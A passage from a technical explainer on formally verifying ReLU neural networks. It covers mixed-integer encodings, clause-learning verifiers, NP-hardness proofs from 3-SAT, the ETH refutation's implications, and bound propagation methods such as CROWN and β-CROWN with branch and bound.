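If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first forces h = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth, h ≤ z − l, has no effect because z is never below l. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second forces h = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third only repeats the bound h ≤ u.

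This is a "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M that often replaces u and −l. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a version with a very large M. Any large enough M eventually gives the right answer, but its size affects how long the solver takes.

The solver first drops the requirement that each a be a whole number and lets it take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an easier problem, called a relaxation, which allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If the relaxation contains no counterexample, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver fixes one of the a's at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process in each case.

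With a fractional a, the constraints allow h to be as large as

u·(z − l) / (u − l).

At z = 0, the true value of h is 0, but the relaxation allows h to reach 1 when the limits on z are −2 and 2, and 500 when they are −1,000 and 1,000.

### The two-input network again

In the small network, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2 on the square around (0, 0), so both ReLUs are unstable and each needs its own variable a. The four activation patterns, in the order of the first section's table, are (a1, a2) = (1, 1), where the output y is 2·x1; (1, 0), where y is x1 + x2; (0, 1), where y is x1 − x2; and (0, 0), where y is 0.

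A solver can cover all four patterns with three cases. In the relaxation, h1 is at most (z1 + 2)/2 and h2 is at most (z2 + 2)/2. These bounds add up to x1 + 2, so the relaxed maximum of y is 3. This is above 2.5, so the solver must split. With a1 = 0, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, which proves the property for both patterns with an inactive first ReLU. With a1 = 1, the relaxed maximum is still 3, so the solver also fixes a2 and gets a maximum of 2 in both cases.

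If the limits were −1,000 and 1,000 instead of −2 and 2, the first relaxed maximum would be 1,001. Fixing a1 alone would leave the maximum above 500 in either case, so the solver would have to examine all four patterns. In a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, tight limits can reduce the number of cases by far more.

### An exact answer for MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier around this encoding and used it on MNIST classifiers, including a network with 4,804 ReLUs trained by a method that makes networks easier to certify. At ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance, the verifier gave a definite result for all 10,000 test images. It found a permitted change that led to a wrong label for 4.38% of them, including those the network already misclassified, and proved the rest robust. This was the first exact adversarial error rate for an MNIST classifier at that radius.

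Earlier methods left the status of 171 pictures unknown, because a strong attack caused errors on 411 pictures while the best certificates left 582 without a proof. The exact verifier found adversarial examples for 27 of the 171 and proved the other 144 robust. It took 3.52 seconds per picture on average, or about ten hours for the whole test set on an eight-processor machine. It was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example to a picture.

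The same verifier also handled a much larger CIFAR-10 network, with 107,496 ReLUs. At ε = 8/255, it reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images, so verifying a network this large is weak evidence that exact verification works on networks people would want to use.

### Why the limits on each neuron decide the speed

Tjeng and colleagues disabled parts of their verifier to see which ones mattered. In one test, they replaced the bounds l and u at each ReLU with −M and M, where M was the larger of u and −l. This loosens the bounds less than an arbitrary large constant would, but the mean time per image still rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds. In another test, they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those within ε of the test image, and the mean time rose to about 58 seconds.

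Tight bounds can show that a ReLU is stable, which removes its integer variable, and they make the relaxation more accurate at the ReLUs that remain unstable. Loose bounds get worse from layer to layer because each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's. The total number of ReLUs matters much less, as the results for MNIST at ε = 0.1 show.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Time per picture (mean) |
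|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for certification | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for certification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Single hidden layer, trained for certification by another method | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at many positions in a picture. The slowest network to verify had the fewest ReLUs, but well over half of them were unstable. The verifier also could not rule out any wrong label in advance for this network, whereas it ruled out between six and seven of the nine wrong labels on average for the small network trained for certification.

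Computing tight limits takes time too. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each sum and ignores any dependence between them. Solving a linear program for each limit is slower but more precise. Tjeng and colleagues try the fast method first and use the slow one only where the sign of z is still unknown, because tighter limits don't improve the encoding of a stable ReLU. This roughly halved the total time.

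A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the same effect in reverse. According to Ladner and colleagues, a program called ReluSplitter rewrites an existing network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function it computes. The property is just as true as before but harder for verifiers to prove.

### Marabou, NeuralSAT and clause learning

Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer method has since replaced that procedure as the default. The new method adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from agreeing and tries to reduce the total to zero, rather than repairing one pair at a time. It then splits on the ReLU that affects the total most. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of 745 problems, and at least ten times as fast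 on 263. Marabou can also pass a problem to Gurobi in the mixed-integer encoding, because each approach does well on problems where the other is slow.

Other researchers have focused on learning from failed cases, a technique that made solvers for purely logical problems much faster. Suppose a verifier has fixed twenty ReLUs and reached a contradiction, but only two of the choices caused it, making ReLU 3 active and ReLU 17 inactive. A simple search would back up one step and might run into the same contradiction many more times. With clause learning, the verifier records a rule, called a clause, that these two choices cannot occur together. This clause excludes a quarter of all activation patterns.

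Reluplex could already undo several splits at once, but unlike NeuralSAT, it did not keep such clauses for later. In NeuralSAT, one component chooses which ReLUs are active, and another computes bounds on the output to test whether those choices allow a counterexample (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). If the search gets stuck, NeuralSAT drops all its choices and starts again, but keeps the clauses. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified by 53%.

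A clause is more useful when it mentions fewer choices. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a separate logic solver and derives each clause from the proof that a case is impossible. The proof is a weighted sum of constraints, so the clause can leave out any choice that plays no part in the sum. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report considerable speed-ups on most of their ACAS Xu and MNIST problems with *DeepCDCL*, another clause-learning verifier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that clauses from one problem can be soundly reused in another when the new problem is a narrower version of the old one. For instance, a combination of choices that is impossible throughout a large ball is also impossible in a smaller ball inside it.

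König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on 79 networks in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They found that no verifier was best on every network, so they suggest running several together. NeuralSAT came fourth in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on bound propagation and branch and bound, run on graphics processors, but still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

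## Why exact verification is NP-hard

Tight bounds and clause learning speed up complete verifiers, but no known complete method is fast on every network. Researchers are very unlikely to find one, because it would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which decades of research have produced no fast algorithm.

### NP and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

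The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D).

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in a clause is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

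A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would put all of NP in P. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), considers this consequence a better reason to believe the unproven claim that P ≠ NP than the many failed attempts to solve NP-complete problems quickly.

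To prove that verification is NP-hard, it is enough to translate 3-SAT into it. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction.

### Turning a formula into a network

A particularly simple reduction appears in a paper by Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value v = x, or v = 1 − x if it is negated. Each clause gets four ReLUs and contributes

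2/3 · [ReLU(v1 − 1/2) + ReLU(v2 − 1/2) + ReLU(v3 − 1/2)] − ReLU((v1 + v2 + v3)/3 − 1/3)

to the output, where v1, v2 and v3 are the values of its literals. If every input is 0 or 1, each true literal adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the fourth ReLU removes any excess.

| True literals in the clause | First three ReLUs add | Fourth ReLU subtracts | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
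| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause therefore contributes 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. Without the fourth ReLU, a clause with three true literals could make up for two false clauses elsewhere.

The verifier must also consider inputs such as 0.4, which are neither true nor false. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 (with 1/2 rounded up) never lowers the output. This can be checked one clause at a time:

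- If a clause is false after rounding, its three literals all had values of at most 1/2. Its first three ReLUs returned zero and the fourth could only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0.
- If a clause is true after rounding, it contributed at most 1/3 before. For any v between 0 and 1, 2/3 · ReLU(v − 1/2) is at most v/3, so the first three terms add up to at most the average of the three values. The fourth term subtracts at least that average minus 1/3.

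The largest output is therefore

(m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves false. Now ask a complete verifier to prove that the output never exceeds m/3 − 1/6. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the maximum is m/3 and the property is false. If none does, the maximum is at most (m − 1)/3 and the property is true. The verifier's answer thus settles whether the formula is satisfiable.

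One of Soltanalian's examples is a formula with three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating some, all or none of the variables. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3. Replacing the clause "A or B or C" with a second copy of another clause raises the maximum to 8/3, because setting all three variables to false then satisfies the whole formula. Both networks have 32 ReLUs, but the property "the output is at most 2.5" is true only of the first.

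This is also a local robustness problem. The permitted inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. The label is A when the output is at most 2.5, and B otherwise. At the centre, each clause contributes −1/6, so the output is −4/3 and the label is A. The network is locally robust at the centre with ε = 1/2 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

The translation turns a formula with 1,000 clauses into a network with 4,000 ReLUs, fewer than the 4,804 in one of the MNIST classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified. Soltanalian checked the formula for the maximum on 18 random examples with up to 188 ReLUs, and an integer-programming solver found the predicted value each time, up to rounding error.

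Networks built from SAT formulas also serve as test problems for verifiers. VNN-COMP 2025, whose entrants included α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum, had a benchmark of this kind called SAT ReLU (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers usually don't know in advance whether a competition property is true, but an ordinary SAT solver can determine this for a property translated from a formula.

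### The 2017 proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues first proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. They reduced 3-SAT to verification, using small groups of ReLUs as "not", "or" and "and" gates. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found two flaws in the proof but saw no reason to doubt its conclusion.

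One flaw concerned inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had added ReLUs that were supposed to reject any input not close to 0 or 1, but these accepted every value in between. A solution could therefore include an input such as 1/2, which corresponds to no truth value. Sälzer and Lange replaced this test with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

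The other flaw was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample as the short evidence, since running the network on it is quick. But inputs are real numbers, and they did not prove that when a counterexample exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern as evidence. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU, and once it is fixed, finding a matching input is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues corrected the first flaw in a later version but not the second. In their extended paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange also prove the missing limit on the number of digits.

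The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is capped at, say, 20, there are at most 2²⁰ activation patterns to try, however many inputs the network has, and exact verification takes polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange then looked for simpler networks that would be easy to verify, mostly without success. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Since ordinary networks easily meet such conditions, they thought it unlikely that anyone would find a practically useful class of networks with a guaranteed polynomial-time verifier.

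### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether a property holds for every permitted input is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable evidence. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve the second problem when they certify a network.

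An algorithm that decides whether a counterexample exists also decides whether the property holds, so the two questions are equally hard to decide. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, some true properties have no short proof.

These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can make verification harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks with fixed-point or floating-point numbers is PSPACE-complete if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes all of NP and coNP.

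### Few inputs or few layers

The reduction from 3-SAT needs one input per variable, so networks with few inputs might be easy to verify. This is partly true for networks with one hidden layer. With two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so 100 ReLUs have at most that many activation patterns, rather than 2¹⁰⁰. A verifier can solve one linear program for each region.

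A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n ReLUs each has at most on the order of nᵈᴸ regions. For an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, this bound is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether a better algorithm could keep d out of the exponent of n, running in time 2ᵈ · n³, for example, instead of nᵈ. They studied the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for some input, and reduced a version of the clique problem to it. The clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another. The reduction turns each clique problem into a network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k.

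As a result, an algorithm that kept d out of the exponent would give an algorithm for cliques that kept k out of the exponent. Most researchers think that is impossible, an assumption written as FPT ≠ W[1]. For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues prove hardness at levels above W[1] in the same hierarchy.

Depth alone can also make verification hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four ReLUs per layer. If the number of layers is unlimited, finding a counterexample is still NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

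Froese and colleagues show that even approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Therefore, if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time incomplete verifier must give very loose bounds on some networks.

### Random noise in the weights

Hard examples might depend on exact coincidences among the weights that would never occur in a real network. Similarly, the simplex method, which Reluplex extends, is exponentially slow on some specially constructed problems but fast on average after small random changes to their numbers.

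Soltanalian shows that noise does not help in the same way here. An adversary chooses any network, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is then added to every weight and constant. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider this containment very unlikely.

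The proof needs formulas whose answers don't change when noise is added to the network. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false. The network's largest output is m/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 0.3m for the second. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between, which leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise disturbs at most about 14m numbers, and on average their combined effect shifts the output by less than 0.01m at any input. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to m, so larger formulas do not need smaller noise. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for m = 64.

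A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore solve 3-SAT almost without error. One would translate the formula, add noise and run the verifier.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness is evidence that no polynomial-time verifier exists, but it doesn't establish how slow verification must be. To prove more specific limits, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

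OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes about

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The factor log log n / √log n slowly shrinks to zero, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

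The refutation leaves one part of the results by Froese and colleagues without support. They had used ETH to show that, for networks of fixed depth, every algorithm has a running time in which the exponent of n grows in proportion to d, so going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method. This lower bound may still be true. Lance Fortnow makes the same point about ETH's other consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

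Stefan Szeider has proposed one replacement, which is to assume directly that a particular clique problem, on a graph arranged as a k × k grid, has no substantially faster algorithm. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, this assumption restores the old lower bound for finding cliques. It should also restore the bound for networks, since the number of inputs grows only in proportion to the clique size.

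Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990 and is weaker than ETH. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not close to that fast. Soltanalian's reduction uses four ReLUs per clause, so by the general rule of Brunner and colleagues, the hypothesis also rules out a complete verifier that takes 2^(k^0.99) steps on every network with k ReLUs. ETH would also have ruled out slightly smaller speedups.

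Verification is NP-hard whether or not ETH holds, because the reduction from 3-SAT is unchanged. What this hardness means in practice depends on P ≠ NP, which is still open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The hardness results by Froese and colleagues that assume FPT ≠ W[1] also stand.

A faster exponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily give a faster verifier. The reduction turns formulas into networks, but using the algorithm for verification requires turning networks into formulas. This is possible, but the formula has to represent the network's arithmetic with true-or-false variables, which can take far more variables than the network has ReLUs. If k ReLUs became k² variables, the new algorithm would take longer than trying all 2ᵏ activation patterns. Fortnow gives the same reason for why the algorithm doesn't help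 with the travelling salesman problem.

Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm to ever beat clause learning, the technique behind practical SAT solvers and NeuralSAT.

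### Worst cases and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks, but these need not resemble the networks that people train. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms when few ReLUs are unstable or when training has left wide margins between the scores.

In the networks built from formulas, every ReLU is unstable if each clause has three different variables. In the small MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues trained for certification, only about 2.5% of the ReLUs were unstable. Their verifier could discard nearly all of the remaining activation patterns without examining them, much as SAT solvers often do with large practical formulas.

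Other trained networks are much slower to verify. Researchers cannot predict which ones from the theorems, so they have to run verifiers to find out.

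## Bound propagation and branch and bound

Sound but incomplete verifiers avoid an exponential search by computing guaranteed bounds on the network's output instead of the exact maximum, but they give no answer when those bounds are too loose. They usually compute the bounds by bound propagation, which carries them through the network's layers. Splitting the problem into cases makes the method complete, and the leading complete verifiers work this way.

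### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives every neuron a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A weighted sum z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. With w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0), the limits on z are

u = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺·uᵢ + wᵢ⁻·lᵢ) and l = b + Σ (wᵢ⁺·lᵢ + wᵢ⁻·uᵢ).

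A ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

The network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. The values z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2, so the ReLU outputs h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 2, and adding these intervals bounds y between 0 and 4. The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it.

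The error comes entirely from the last addition. No single input makes both h1 and h2 equal to 2, but an interval contains no information about which inputs produce its endpoints, so adding the two intervals allows both extremes at once.

These errors compound in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise bounds with intervals in parts of several networks, which reduced the communication between processors. The final bounds moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by as much as 792 in a six-layer network. Intervals are still useful, particularly for training networks to be certifiable, because they require so little computation.

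### Linear bounds and the backward pass of CROWN

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. A stable ReLU is already linear. For an unstable one, with l below zero and u above it, CROWN uses

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

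The upper line joins the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN works backwards from the last layer:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. It replaces each ReLU output with its upper line if the weight is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
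3. The result is a weighted sum of the numbers entering those ReLUs. CROWN rewrites each of these in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collects the terms.
4. It repeats the last two steps until only the network's inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

In the example, each chord is (z + 2)/2. The two chords add up to x1 + 2, as in the integer program's relaxation, so y is at most 3. The x2 terms cancel because CROWN collects terms before it inserts any limits. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4, but still not below 2.5.

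The chords require l and u for every hidden neuron, so CROWN first runs a separate backward pass for each neuron, layer by layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows polynomially, as m²n³. In 2018, one processor core could handle a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute. The method also works for S-shaped functions such as the logistic curve, with tangents and chords as the bounding lines.

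Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. On two large networks, CROWN's certified radii were on average 19–21% larger than Fast-Lin's for MNIST and 26% larger for CIFAR-10. The average CIFAR-10 radius in ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, still far below the common test radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

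Other researchers arrived at similar methods through abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking sets of values instead of single values. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a verifier encloses the permitted inputs in a simple shape and passes it through each layer, so that the shape always contains every value those inputs can produce. Interval propagation uses boxes. AI2, a verifier from 2018, used zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments to a central point. Several neurons can share a segment, which preserves some of the relationship between their values. Zonotope methods usually bound an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does. DeepPoly, from 2019, lets the two slopes differ, as CROWN does. Kaulen and colleagues list two entrants in the 2025 competition,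 CORA and PyRAT, that still use zonotopes.

These methods give the following ranges for y.

| Method | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotopes | −1 | 3 |
| CROWN, slopes set by the 2018 rule (α = 1) | −2 | 3 |
| CROWN, α = 0 | 0 | 3 |

The rule that minimises the area gives the worst lower bound here, because the best slope for a ReLU depends on the rest of the network.

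### The convex relaxation barrier

Changing α cannot improve the upper limit of 3, because that limit depends only on the chords. A linear-programming solver can use more constraints on each ReLU at once (h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the chord). Together they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) With both triangles, the solver still finds a maximum of 3. At the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1, the triangles allow h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, although both are really 1.

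Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only the limits of its input z, cannot give a better bound than the triangle relaxation. This applies to intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and several methods based on the dual form of the problem.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much the best possible method of this kind would gain. That method solves two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, then one more for each wrong label. This is far too slow for ordinary use, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran a fast relaxation, an attack, and the exact integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit.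 The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs.

| Training | ε | Attack found an error | Exact verifier gave no certificate | Best relaxation gave no certificate | Fast relaxation gave no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

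For the network trained on attacks, the exact verifier certified at least 27% of the test images that no single-ReLU relaxation could. The gap nearly disappeared for the network trained for certification, so the barrier depends heavily on how the network was trained.

Salman and colleagues also compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest adversarial example an attack found, using ten pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the MNIST networks not trained for certification, that distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. The attack may have missed closer adversarial examples, so the relaxation may not cause the whole gap.

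### Constraints that get past the barrier

One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons together. In the example, |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2 on the square, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is enough to prove the property. In a larger network, a constraint like this would cover one small group of neurons among many. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes such constraints automatically. It verified up to 14% more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods.

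*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one ReLU at a time, but relates its output to the individual inputs of its sum, not just the total z. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer. The barrier does not apply because the bounds use more than the range of z.

Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), was the first bound propagation method that could use such constraints in general form. It takes them from an integer-programming solver, which generates them routinely. A later method, BICCOS, derives them from cases that the verifier has already ruled out, much as NeuralSAT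 learns clauses.

### Splitting restores completeness

When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits it into smaller problems and bounds each one separately. As in the exact methods, a verifier can split an unstable ReLU into an active case and an inactive case, neither of which needs a relaxation. In the example, CROWN needs the same splits as the integer program but does not need a linear-programming solver.

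| Case | CROWN's upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 | Proved |
| First ReLU on | (3·x1 + x2 + 2)/2 | 3 | Split again |
| Both ReLUs on | 2·x1 | 2 | Proved |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | Proved |

The proof is complete when every leaf, meaning a case at the end of a branch, has a bound below 2.5. This proof has three leaves, but in the worst case the number of leaves still grows exponentially.

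The choice of which ReLU to split makes a large difference. A popular rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. Another, filtered smart branching, computes the bounds for a few of the most promising candidates before choosing. Both are heuristics, and *E-Globe* (2026) states that most branching rules are too.

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting the example's square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three boxes, on which CROWN's upper bounds are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. Each box is smaller than the square, so the limits on z1 and z2 are tighter and the chords lie closer to the ReLUs. Input splitting suits controllers with a handful of inputs, but not images with 3,072. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor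 (GPU).

### α-CROWN and β-CROWN

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these linear programs with an improved version of CROWN, now called α-CROWN, which makes the slopes α adjustable. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes and uses it to improve the bound step by step, the same method used to train networks. Every choice of α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps without losing soundness.

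If the limits l and u on the hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes used to compute those limits, which narrows the triangles and sometimes gives a tighter bound than the linear program. The verifier was about 30 times faster than basic branch and bound with linear programming.

However, CROWN bounds each neuron over the whole input set, so it may ignore the condition that defines a case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that splitting a neuron may then fail to tighten the bounds directly. Ignoring the condition can even make the search incomplete. Suppose that x1 lies between 0.1 and 1 in the example, and the property is that y stays above 0.1. The property holds because y is at least z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at least 0.2. After splitting both ReLUs, the verifier reaches the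 case where both are off. The output is then 0, which seems to violate the property. No input belongs to this case, since z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 together imply x1 ≤ 0, but CROWN does not detect this, and there is no ReLU left to split. Xu and colleagues used a linear-programming solver to check for such contradictions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver by adding the conditions to the backward pass. Each split ReLU gets a multiplier β, which can be any number from zero upwards. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier adds β·z if the ReLU is off and subtracts β·z if it is on. Neither change can raise the output for inputs that belong to the case, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the contradictory case above, with the same β for both ReLUs,

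y ≥ 0 + β·z1 + β·z2 = 2β·x1 ≥ 0.2β.

With β = 1 the bound is 0.2, which closes the case. Increasing β raises the bound without limit, which is possible only because the case contains no inputs. The verifier adjusts β and α together using the same gradient method. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete.

Both methods suit GPUs because a backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for thousands of cases at once. Linear-programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier that used linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average, examined 1,021 cases and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN took 118 seconds, examined 208,018 cases and ran out of time on 3%. That is about 0.6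 milliseconds per case for β-CROWN and 2.3 seconds for the older verifier, although the two ran on different hardware.

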